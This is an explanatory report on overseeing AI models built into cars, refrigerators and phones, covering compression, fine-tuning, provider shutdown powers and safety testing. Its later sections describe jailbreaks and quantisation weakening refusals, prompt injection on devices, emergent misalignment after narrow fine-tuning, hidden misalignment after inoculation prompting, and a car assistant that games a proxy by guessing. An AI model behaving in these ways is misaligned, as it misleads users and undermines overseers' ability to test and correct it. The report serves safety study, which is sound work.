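# Overseeing many small AI models embedded in products, compared with a few general agents

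## What changes when AI runs inside products instead of on a provider's servers?

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a developer adjusts by training the program on examples. The best-known models, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres, and people use them over the internet. Other models run inside products, such as a car's voice assistant, a refrigerator's camera, a glucose sensor or a factory robot. Some manufacturers make these models by shrinking and retraining another company's general model.

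Moving AI into products matters for two problems in AI safety: alignment, which is whether a system pursues what its designers and users intend, and oversight, which is whether people can see what the system is doing, correct it and stop it. If a driver complains of stuffy air and the car's assistant turns up the seat heating, that is a minor alignment fault under this broad definition. Oversight here means whether the carmaker finds out about the fault and can fix the cars it has already sold.

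### Embedded, hosted and hybrid systems

Inference means running a trained model to get an output. Training is a large and mostly one-time expense, while inference uses energy for as long as the model is in service (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*). Because training costs so much, it makes sense for many firms to adapt their products from the same base model, a general model that is trained once. For example, several automotive projects have started from Phi-3 mini, a small language model from Microsoft with 3.8 billion parameters.

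A hosted model runs on its provider's servers. For example, when an office worker asks Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to build a slide in PowerPoint, the request can go to an Anthropic model if the customer's administrator has enabled Anthropic's models there.

An embedded model serves the functions of the product it is built into. For example, the automotive supplier Cerence (2024) made a car assistant by fine-tuning Phi-3, which means training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples. The assistant runs on the head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen. It takes commands for temperature, windows and seats, and can work without a connection.

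Many products do some of their AI work on the device and some on a server. According to Samsung (2025), the camera in its Bespoke AI refrigerator used to work entirely on the device, recognising up to 37 kinds of fresh food, plus 50 packaged foods that the owner had registered. In May 2026, a software update began connecting refrigerators already in American kitchens to Gemini, Google's general model. Samsung (2026) promises that they will identify many more products, but this requires Wi-Fi and a Samsung account.

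The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency, published guidance on edge AI that took effect on July 15, 2026. It uses the term for AI that runs its model and reaches its decisions "on or near the device where data is generated". The "edge" is the part of a network where phones, cars and sensors sit. The Centre adds that edge AI is often hybrid, with devices processing data locally but relying on the cloud for model updates, coordination, fallback support or telemetry (the measurements that devices send back to their operator). Edge AI ranges from if/then rules in a safety interlock to language models and autonomous robots. Much of it has little in common with a chatbot; aligning a pressure alarm, for example, is a matter of setting the right threshold.

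Four risks set edge AI apart, in the Centre's account:

- Attackers may get at a model, and at the data it handles, when both sit on the device.
- A device without a connection may wait longer for security fixes and for anyone to check on it.
- Privacy may suffer.
- An autonomous system may have acted before a person can step in.

In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) describe models on devices as more vulnerable to tampering and theft than models in data centres, which have several layers of security.

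Products that run AI locally can still expose private data, although manufacturers sell local processing as a way to keep data at home. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that many devices ship with cloud services switched on by default. A device that analyses images locally may also be open to intruders through its network connection. Oesch and colleagues describe how hackers in 2021 reached 150,000 live customer cameras that ran AI on the device. The cameras came from Verkada, a security camera company with weak passwords and poor network controls.

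Speed is the least distinctive item on the list, because a hosted agent can also act faster than anyone can follow. But a model on a device may act physically, and the people who understand it may be unavailable.

### From base model to product

*Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling* (Sowti Khiabani, Atif and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual technical detail how a Mercedes-Benz project adapted Phi-3 mini to run in a car's head unit. Microsoft trained the model and decided to publish it, but the researchers made every change after they downloaded it.

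*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, explains that devices have limited memory, computing power and energy. Even a small language model can need more of these than a car can provide, so the team began by compressing Phi-3 mini, which passes its input through 32 layers in turn. They measured how much each run of eight layers changed the model's internal signal and deleted the run that changed it least, which left 2.8 billion parameters. To make a smaller version, with 1.8 billion, they also removed the least active parts of the remaining layers.

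The cut models struggled to form coherent sentences, and the researchers wrote that these models "lose their alignment". The team repaired them with more training on general web text, a process called healing. The first 5,000 steps brought back correct sentences but almost none of the original model's factual knowledge, so the team continued for another 45,000 steps and 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They then used a public dataset to train the model to follow instructions. By this stage, much of what shaped the model's behaviour was data chosen by the carmaker rather than by Microsoft.

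To fine-tune the model, the team generated 25,000 examples of requests that eight vehicle functions could answer, including seat heating and ambient lighting, and 500 examples of plausible requests that the car could not fulfil. For example, the model was meant to politely refuse a request to teleport the car to Hawaii. The team gave each function its own symbol in the model's vocabulary, and when the model produces that symbol, the car's software carries out the command. The team also quantised the model, storing its numbers at 4-bit precision so that it needed less than two gigabytes of memory. The finished versions chose the right function and settings in 84 to 88 per cent of tests, compared with 75 per cent for the speech system then in production.

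A company that turns such a model into a product still has to write its standing instructions and connect it to the rest of the machine, and this integration step matters for safety. In the function descriptions that Sowti Khiabani and colleagues wrote, cabin temperature runs from 60 to 84 degrees Fahrenheit and seat heating from 0 to 3. A carmaker can enforce limits like these in ordinary code, so that they apply whatever the model produces.

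Another firm often adapts the base model before it reaches the manufacturer. Cerence, for example, fine-tunes Phi-3 and sells the result to carmakers, who can install it as an embedded-only system, part of a hybrid, or a backup to a cloud service. Phi-3 is open to anyone, but Cerence lists its version as proprietary and not available for public download. Outside researchers can therefore examine Phi-3 but not the version that drivers use.

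After the sale, the manufacturer usually controls updates because it runs the channel that delivers them. The owner can still block updates, for example by keeping a refrigerator off the network. The maker of the base model can't send updates directly to the product. Microsoft updated Phi-3 mini in July 2024, but the Mercedes-Benz team had built on the earlier version and would have had to repeat the pruning, healing and fine-tuning to benefit from the new one.

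When support ends, the manufacturer stops sending corrections, but the model can keep running as long as the hardware lasts. Disposal is then left to the device's owner. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to wipe retired devices, destroy the encryption keys and revoke the credentials. A hospital may do this, but a household probably will not.

### What a provider can do from one place

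The provider of a hosted model can read logs, filter requests, suspend accounts, replace the model and switch it off, all without touching any customer's equipment.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI identified a propaganda operation by reading what users had asked ChatGPT for, then banned the whole cluster of accounts. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that the company already refused access from Russia, but the operators had disguised their location. They gave themselves away by writing to ChatGPT in Russian, asking for comments in English and other languages, and telling it to hide any linguistic clue to their origin.

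A provider can replace a model on its own servers just as quickly. In the spring of 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update for everyone (Fortune, 2025), after just three days according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. Users did not have to install anything. However, a provider's mistakes can spread in the same way. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced a notice in which Anthropic admitted that a change to its inference software had degraded some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours, until the company reversed it.

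The off switch is the bluntest of the five. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its new model, Claude Fable 5. To comply, the company disabled Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all its customers, the BBC reported (Sekulich, 2026, *Anthropic suspends new AI tools over US government security concerns*). Fable 5 has since returned to the market.

The maker of a hosted model does not always hold these powers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models on a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a model's maker delivers a copy and then has no access to the logs, prompts or answers. For Claude Fable 5 and its two successors, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them. Anthropic, which makes the models, requires this review as a condition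 of access, though approved customers can obtain an exemption. AWS keeps nothing for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's oversight of these customers therefore depends on a contract with AWS, which carries out any review.

The table compares the five powers across four arrangements. For products, the powers belong mainly to the manufacturer, or to the firm that runs the server behind the product.

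| Power | Hosted model | Hybrid product | Model on the device | Open-weight copy that nobody supervises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Yes, within contracts and privacy settings | Only for requests that reach the server | Only what the device records and sends back | No |
| Filter requests | Yes, with filters that can change at any time | Yes on the server; built-in filters on the device | Only with filters built into the product | No; the user can remove any filter |
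| Suspend accounts | Yes | Yes for server functions; local ones may continue | Only if the device checks an account or licence | No |
| Replace the model | At once, for everyone | At once on the server; by update on the device | By update, as devices connect | No; old copies remain |
| Switch it off | Yes | Yes on the server; the local model may carry on | Only with a remote switch and a connection | No |

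When inference moves onto the device, the provider keeps most of its powers over the model, but they become slower and less certain. Switching the model off can also be dangerous, because a model steering a car, unlike a chatbot, can't safely stop unless something else takes over. For this reason the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wants every autonomous or safety-relevant system to have an override or shutdown control that does not rely on the AI's cooperation, and wants operators to test it regularly. Part of the oversight therefore passes from the provider to the person next to the machine, who may notice a fault long before any server detects it.

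The organisation that runs the model can also gain. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) lists control over updates and configuration among the advantages of local models, since no outside vendor can change the system overnight. A company with the staff to use that control may be better off than a customer of a hosted service, but a company without that staff has taken on a job that the provider used to do.

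Hybrid products pair a cloud model with a small model on the device. The engineering firm FEV has worked with Microsoft on an in-car system in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, stands in for larger cloud models, according to S&P Global's *FEV partners with Microsoft on in-car AI using small language models*. If the cloud model goes down or its provider suspends it, the driver still gets answers, but from a model with different training, and the server's logs have a gap for that period.

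An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, copy and alter. Its use can still be supervised when a company is responsible for it, as a manufacturer is for a descendant of Phi-3 in a car. The last column of the table covers copies for which no company is responsible. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) examines how far cloud companies could monitor the customers who rent their hardware. Inspecting what those customers do might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden from the machine's owner while it is processed, and it is doubtful that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. Watching for unusual amounts of computation would catch only misuse that needs enough of it to stand out. Neither method would cover a copy running on someone's own laptop.

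### Where a model runs and how general it is

Where a model runs is separate from how general it is, though people often speak of embedded AI and narrow AI as if they were the same thing. A model's location largely determines who can see, correct and stop it. Its generality affects how much there is to test and how far its behaviour can stray from the product's purpose.

In business software, a button that summarises a document has a narrow function, but the model behind it may be one of the most general in existence, running on a third company's server. Microsoft distinguishes models that it hosts itself, models from subprocessors (outside firms that handle data on Microsoft's behalf and under its terms), and models from independent processors, which apply their own terms. Since June 2026, some Copilot requests can run on OpenAI's own infrastructure instead of Microsoft's (Berry, 2026).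 The customer's administrator can turn some of these models on or off, but the employee who presses the button has little reason to know which company is processing the request.

An assistant that runs inside a product can also have abilities the product doesn't need. Cerence's assistant can run entirely inside the car, yet Cerence advertises that it will name a popular film shot in Hollywood and explain the plot. This breadth comes from the base model and brings some of a chatbot's weaknesses. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that small language models on devices are open to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model reads.

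Samsung's refrigerator used to recognize a fixed list of 37 fresh foods, so a tester could put every one of them in front of the camera. A general model on a server now helps with the same task, and no tester can try everything an owner might put on the shelf. Samsung also notes that the recognition models may change periodically. However, an engineer can replace a faulty model on the server without sending anything to the refrigerators.

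## How capable are embedded models, and how widely are they used?

A model small enough to fit in a product is weaker than the best hosted models of the same date, but it may match those of a year or two earlier. Researchers often express this gap as a lag in months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models available at the time. The lag depends heavily on the hardware, because a gaming computer can hold a model several times larger than a phone can.

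### How far small models lag

The newest estimate for a single consumer graphics card, published by the AI research institute Epoch AI in August 2025, is that the best open-weight models that fit on one lag the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit on Nvidia's best gaming card, about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the best open-weight models within those limits and another to the scores of the best models of any kind, then measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

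The lag may be longer in everyday use because, Epoch warns, developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its running list of work on the subject, had no newer figure for consumer hardware in late November 2026. Epoch's more recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size. It found an average lag of four months from January to May 2026, or six by a stricter definition of catching up. But the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters, far too many for a gaming card, so this figure is a poor guide to the models used in products.

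The evidence for laptops is indirect. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists laptop tests as planned for late 2026 on its results page, *Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*. An expensive laptop can hold larger models than a gaming graphics card can. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on an Apple M4 Max chip with 128 GB of memory. On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, that model is roughly level with o3-mini, a hosted model released six months earlier. New laptops designed for local AI also work best with 128 GB, and Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, points out how much that memory costs. Ordinary laptops have less memory, so the models they can run will be further behind hosted ones.

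On science questions, phones are roughly one and a half to two years behind hosted models, based on comparing recent scores with Epoch's dated ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* gives results for a family of open models released in April 2026, two of which, E4B and E2B, can run offline on a phone. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, E4B scored 58.6 per cent, a level hosted models had passed by September 2024, about 19 months earlier. E2B scored 43.4 per cent, close to the frontier at the end of 2023. Larger models on newer phones do better. The best of the 41 compressed models in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) scored 79 per cent on the same test, a level hosted models reached in February 2025.

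They fall further behind on work with many steps. The table compares the two phone models with the largest Gemma 4, which needs a gaming graphics card or a workstation. In the last test, a model handles customers' requests in a simulated shop by operating the shop's software.

| Test (per cent correct) | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.2 | 69.4 | 60.0 |
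| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 84.3 | 58.6 | 43.4 |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 80.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| Shop tasks with tools (τ2-bench) | 86.4 | 57.5 | 29.4 |

Artificial Analysis reports that small models score near zero on the longest agent tests, which consist of many-step tasks that these models rarely finish.

A phone's owner may also be unwilling to wait for the best answer. In the August 2026 tests, Nanbeige4.2-3B tied with LFM2.5-2.6B for the highest average score, 63, when it could use up to 16,000 tokens. With only a minute to write each answer on an iPhone 17 Pro, Nanbeige4.2-3B fell to 18, because most of its reasoning never finished, and LFM2.5-2.6B fell to 38. Liquid AI, which makes LFM2.5-2.6B, ran the speed tests, and Artificial Analysis ran the tests of ability.

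### Why they improve, and what fits in memory

Memory is the first limit on an embedded model. A model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 GB if each parameter is stored at 16 bits, or 2 GB at 4 bits. An iPhone 17 Pro has 12 GB for everything it runs, so the 8 GB version would crowd out most other apps, while the 2 GB version would leave room for them.

The parameters are only part of the sum. A model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and the software around it takes some too. Epoch's calculation for the RTX 4090, whose 24 GB come to about 22.4 GiB in the binary units that computers use, went as follows:

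- 13.6 GiB for 27 billion parameters, at slightly over 4 bits each;
- 6.6 GiB for a text of about 8,000 tokens;
- 2 GiB for the software.

A reasoning model may generate 20,000 tokens before answering, which would raise the second figure to about 15 GiB and leave room for only a much smaller model.

Quantisation makes a model somewhat less accurate. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, going from 8 bits to 4 lowered its accuracy from 40.5 to 38 per cent and cut the time per question from 55 seconds to 37. These results don't show whether a model's safety training survives compression as well as its accuracy does.

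Small models have also improved through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a large one. The Chinese company DeepSeek used text written by its large reasoning model, R1, to train smaller models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading hosted models of 2024, at reasoning. Improvements in large models can lead to better small ones, since a better large model can produce better training material.

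Developers also train models on far more data. According to Epoch AI, training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models get about 20 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends. That rule, from a 2022 study, is meant to produce the best model from a fixed training budget. It leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, so a developer who expects millions of people to use a small model has good reason to train it for much longer.

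A third change is the use of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B has about 8 billion parameters but uses around one billion at a time. It finished a standard request on the iPhone 17 Pro in under six seconds, while two conventional models of similar size took more than 25 seconds. The design saves little memory, because the phone still has to hold all 8 billion parameters.

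### What ships, and how much people use it

Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes models sized for "billions of Android devices", laptop graphics cards and developers' workstations. It does not give the number of phones that actually run one of the models, and a phone needs several free gigabytes to run the larger ones.

The products described earlier differ in where their models run. Cerence moved a language model into the car, Samsung linked its refrigerator to a server, and the models behind Microsoft's Copilot stay in data centres. In these cases, at least, AI is spreading into products faster than inference is spreading onto devices.

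Much more of the work could move to local models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models that can run on local hardware on a million standalone questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts. The best local model of 2023 handled 23 per cent of the questions, and the best of 2025 handled 71 per cent. A model handled a ChatGPT prompt if another AI model judged its answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. That is a lower bar than matching the best hosted systems. The study's headline figure of 89 per cent is less useful because it counts a question as handled if any of the local models got it right, and no product could choose among them that well without already knowing the answer.

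These percentages measure what local models could do, but the same researchers write that most requests still went to large hosted models in 2025. Local inference is hard to count because a model that works offline leaves no record on a server, and a hybrid product may split a single request between the device and the cloud. Claims about the share of AI that runs "at the edge" therefore deserve some suspicion unless they explain how the share was measured.

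### The economics of routine agent work

Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argue that small models should do most of the work inside AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to operate other software. They define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds quickly enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

They argue that most requests agents send to a model are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting a date from a document or writing a command in a fixed format. Developers write long prompts to confine a general model to these jobs. In their view, a small model fine-tuned for one of these jobs should do as well, and serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. A small model that has learned only one format is also less likely to reply in the wrong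 one.

A company can use its agent's requests as training data for small models. It records the requests, removes personal information, groups similar ones, and fine-tunes a small model on each group. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for each model. Belcak and colleagues would still use a large model for open-ended conversation and difficult reasoning.

One objection to using small models is that a large model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. Proponents of small models reply that fine-tuning can close the gap, and that an agent breaks difficult problems into steps simple enough for a small model. Some evidence supports the claim about fine-tuning. The Mercedes-Benz team's fine-tuned model, for instance, chose correctly among eight vehicle functions more often than the system it was meant to replace. The claim about agents assumes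 that something has divided the problem correctly, and small models are bad at that kind of planning.

Another objection concerns cost, and Belcak and colleagues concede that the question is still open. A data centre can process many people's requests together. On the same Nvidia chip, Saad-Falcon and colleagues got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per unit of energy by handling 64 requests at once as by handling them one at a time. A device with one owner can't do this, so it may lose much of what it saves by using a smaller model. Phones partly compensate by drawing very little power. The iPhone 16 Pro used about half as much energy per correct answer as the M4 Max, though it took ten times as long. A small model in a data centre benefits from both its size and the shared processing. The economic case is therefore stronger for small models than for embedded ones, although a manufacturer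 may still prefer to run the model on the device because the owner pays for the hardware and electricity.

Hybrids can also save money. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million requests, with software that sent each one either to a small local model or to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, the system used 64 per cent less energy and cost 59 per cent less than sending everything to the large model. The simulation assumed that every badly routed request ended up with the large model, but in a real product some could end up with a small model, which could give a wrong answer that nobody notices.

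The strongest argument against small models is that companies already use large ones for the same routine work. Belcak and colleagues blame heavy investment in data centres, unsuitable benchmarks and a lack of publicity. A simpler explanation is that failures are expensive. In the shop test, Gemma 4 E4B failed about four tasks in ten and the 31-billion-parameter version about one in seven. If a member of staff has to sort out each failure, the extra wages can easily exceed the savings on inference. Neither model was trained specifically for that shop, so the test doesn't show how much fine-tuning would help. But a company that uses one general model for everything also avoids training, testing and updating a separate model for each job.

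### Which risks need a frontier model?

Some risks depend on what the most capable models can do. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A phone-sized model that can't finish a long task is unlikely to be able to do the same. Epoch also found that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so a hosted provider's restrictions may hold back a new kind of attack for only about that long. An attacker can run the model on a separate machine from the target, and a device that waits months for a security update is easier to attack than a browser.

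Other risks require only wide deployment. Suppose a car assistant misinterprets one command in a million, and ten million cars each receive 20 commands a day. The model would look almost perfect in testing but make 200 mistakes a day across those cars. Even a camera with no language model can expose a family's private life.

A model also needs little capability to give bad advice. In Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, the best phone-sized model recalled only 15 per cent of the facts. LFM2.5-2.6B usually declined to answer when it couldn't recall a fact, scoring 79 per cent for avoiding false answers, but one version of Qwen3.5 9B scored 1 per cent because it almost always guessed. For a product that answers questions offline, that difference may matter more than the overall score, on which Qwen came within a few points of the leaders.

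A hybrid product such as Samsung's refrigerator can carry both kinds of risk, because it sits in many kitchens and can send requests to one of the most capable models in the world.

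## Does a model stay safe after it is compressed, fine-tuned and built into a product?

A safety test result applies to the exact model that the testers ran. The Mercedes-Benz team changed Phi-3 mini, so Microsoft's measurements of the original might not hold for the model in the car.

Altered copies of a base model multiply quickly. Suppose a manufacturer keeps three versions of a base model in service, stores each at four levels of precision for hardware of different ages, fine-tunes it for ten products and writes five sets of standing instructions for different markets. The result is 3 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 600 configurations. A safety test with 500 prompts would produce 300,000 answers, and a person or another model would have to judge each one. Many of the 600 configurations may behave much like the original, but the experiments below suggest that a manufacturer can't tell in advance which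 ones won't.

### Quantisation can change answers without changing the average

Engineers usually accept a compressed model if it scores about as well as the original, but this check misses changes in individual answers. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with quantised copies on seven sets of questions. Up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although accuracy moved by 2 points at most.

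The changes nearly cancel out because rounding a model's parameters tends to change a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. In a multiple-choice test, the model gives each option a probability, and rounding shifts those probabilities slightly. A small shift changes the answer only when the top two options have similar probabilities, and the gap between them is smaller, on average, when the answer is wrong. In Llama 2 70B, one method of 4-bit quantisation changed 5 per cent of the correct answers and 13 per cent of the incorrect ones. Suppose such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Quantisation would change 30 of the right answers and 52 of the 400 wrong ones. If half of those 52 become right, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

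The same thing happens to image classifiers, the kind of model that recognises food in a refrigerator. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted four of them and a small text model with standard tools for running models on phones and other hardware. All 34 conversions that kept full precision reproduced every decision of the original models. At 8 bits, some conversions ruined the model's accuracy, which any check would catch. Four others kept it but still changed 2.4 to 4.1 per cent of decisions, including the label on one photograph, which went from golden retriever to cocker spaniel.

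Two builds of a model can differ even when the engineers follow the same procedure. The tools set their rounding scales from a sample of images, and when Rane drew a second sample, the two builds of one model gave different results for 3.4 per cent of images. These tests used ordinary computer processors and graphics chips, and a phone's chip may round differently.

### What happens to refusals

The safety of a chat model is usually measured by how often it refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, checked 51 combinations of model and storage format, none with a model much larger than 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A manufacturer who tested safety only where quality had dropped would have approved all nine. The largest fall in refusals was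 in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 compressed with GPTQ, a popular 4-bit method, and its quality score rose by 8 points.

Some reported safety losses come partly from the way researchers count refusals. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) studied eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Its first detector searched each answer for stock phrases and found only a third of the refusals that human annotators had marked, in a sample that deliberately included some of the detector's known failures. One family of models wrote "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the list of phrases did not contain. After calibration against the human labels, the estimated average increase in harmful compliance from 4-bit storage was a modest 2.6 points, but the effect varied widely between models. When measured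 with a corrected phrase detector, one model's refusals fell by 18.5 points and several models' refusals hardly changed.

No compression method is safest for every model. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 1,067 difficult questions. Another model judged the answers, after a check showed that it agreed with human experts 92 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of safe answers. QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral.

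| Storage | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers an explanation for such reversals. Storing a model at 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of sixteen values, which leaves a particular pattern of small errors. Kaya compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their 4-bit copies. In a test designed to weaken refusals, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 24 per cent of requests, up from 18 per cent for the original. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B changed in the opposite direction, complying with 35 per cent of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), down from 45 per cent. But it also refused more harmless requests that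 were worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change.

Kaya then gave the two affected models random errors of the same size. Across six such copies of each model, there was almost no change on average. The effect scaled with the size of the real rounding error, and reversing the error appeared to reverse the effect. So the effect depends on the particular pattern of rounding, which differs in every build. With half the real error, Llama could still predict ordinary text almost as well as before and would probably have passed a routine quality check, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower.

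None of the 8-bit builds changed significantly, so the practical advice is to use 8 bits where memory allows and to test every 4-bit build against its original. An 8-bit model takes about twice as much memory as a 4-bit one, which makes it harder to fit on a phone. *Q-resafe* (2025) proposes a way to patch a model's safety after quantisation, but the patched copy is another variant to test.

### Fine-tuning can spread beyond its subject

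*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found that a small amount of further training can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the new examples are harmless. A carmaker that teaches a model about seat heating may therefore unintentionally weaken the model's safeguards.

Training a model on bad examples in one area can also make it misbehave in others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It appeared in about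 20 per cent of answers to a selected set of questions, compared with none from the original model. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a lesson.

These models usually went on refusing openly harmful requests. A manufacturer that tests only refusals could therefore miss the problem entirely.

GPT-4o is far larger than any model that fits in a car, and Betley and colleagues found the effect nearly absent in weaker models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment only in the two largest instruction-tuned ones, with 235 and 671 billion parameters. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned, including the smallest. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026)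 also reports that after training on medical, financial or sports data, 27 to 35 per cent of answers outside the training subject were misaligned.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link between a model's size and how badly it behaves after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.22, Llama 3.3 70B 0.31 and Ministral 3 14B 0.57. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method applied to only part of its unusual architecture. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the trend for insecure code in Schreiber and Goldstein depends on models above 200 billion parameters, and Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion. At the sizes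 that fit in products, being small offers little protection against bad behaviour after fine-tuning.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same prompts and found almost no misalignment, so a carmaker with correct examples has little reason to expect it. A manufacturer is more likely to train a product on reckless advice by accident, using data nobody has checked properly, than deliberately. Developers often generate training examples with another model, and Betley and colleagues describe later work in which synthetic bad advice on subjects including car maintenance caused misalignment.

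### Defences during training

The simplest defence is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of models while training them to write insecure code. In five of the seven training runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier copy had learned at least 90 per cent of the task and showed no significant misalignment. They had no access to such copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to 3 per cent of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

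Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared when the models had learned about 39 per cent of the task, and no run reached 90 per cent without becoming misaligned. Betley and colleagues are more pessimistic even about code. They followed a 32-billion-parameter model through training and concluded that early stopping would not be enough, because the model was still getting better at the task as the misalignment grew.

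Retraining on good examples is another remedy, but there is reason to doubt quick repairs of this kind. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice, then appeared to cure it with only 40 good examples. The retrained model also seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They take this as a reason to doubt how robust emergent misalignment is.

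Some methods of reducing misalignment mainly hide it. Inoculation prompting, for example, alters the training data to suppress an unwanted behaviour. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to 3 per cent, but suitable prompts could bring much of it back. A manufacturer still has to test the resulting model after using any of these methods.

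### What misalignment looks like in a narrow product

A misaligned car assistant is more likely to pursue a poor proxy, a measurable target that stands in for what the user needs, than to talk about enslaving humanity. For example, if a developer grades an assistant on how many commands it completes, the assistant may learn to guess when it should ask. Only about 2 per cent of the Mercedes-Benz team's examples were requests that the model should decline.

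People also use products in ways their makers never intended. A driver with chest pain may ask the car what to do, although the engineers tested its assistant on controlling the windows and seats. Phone-sized models recall few facts, so a fluent answer could easily be wrong. The safest reply would be to tell the driver to call an ambulance, and a developer has to train or program the assistant to say that.

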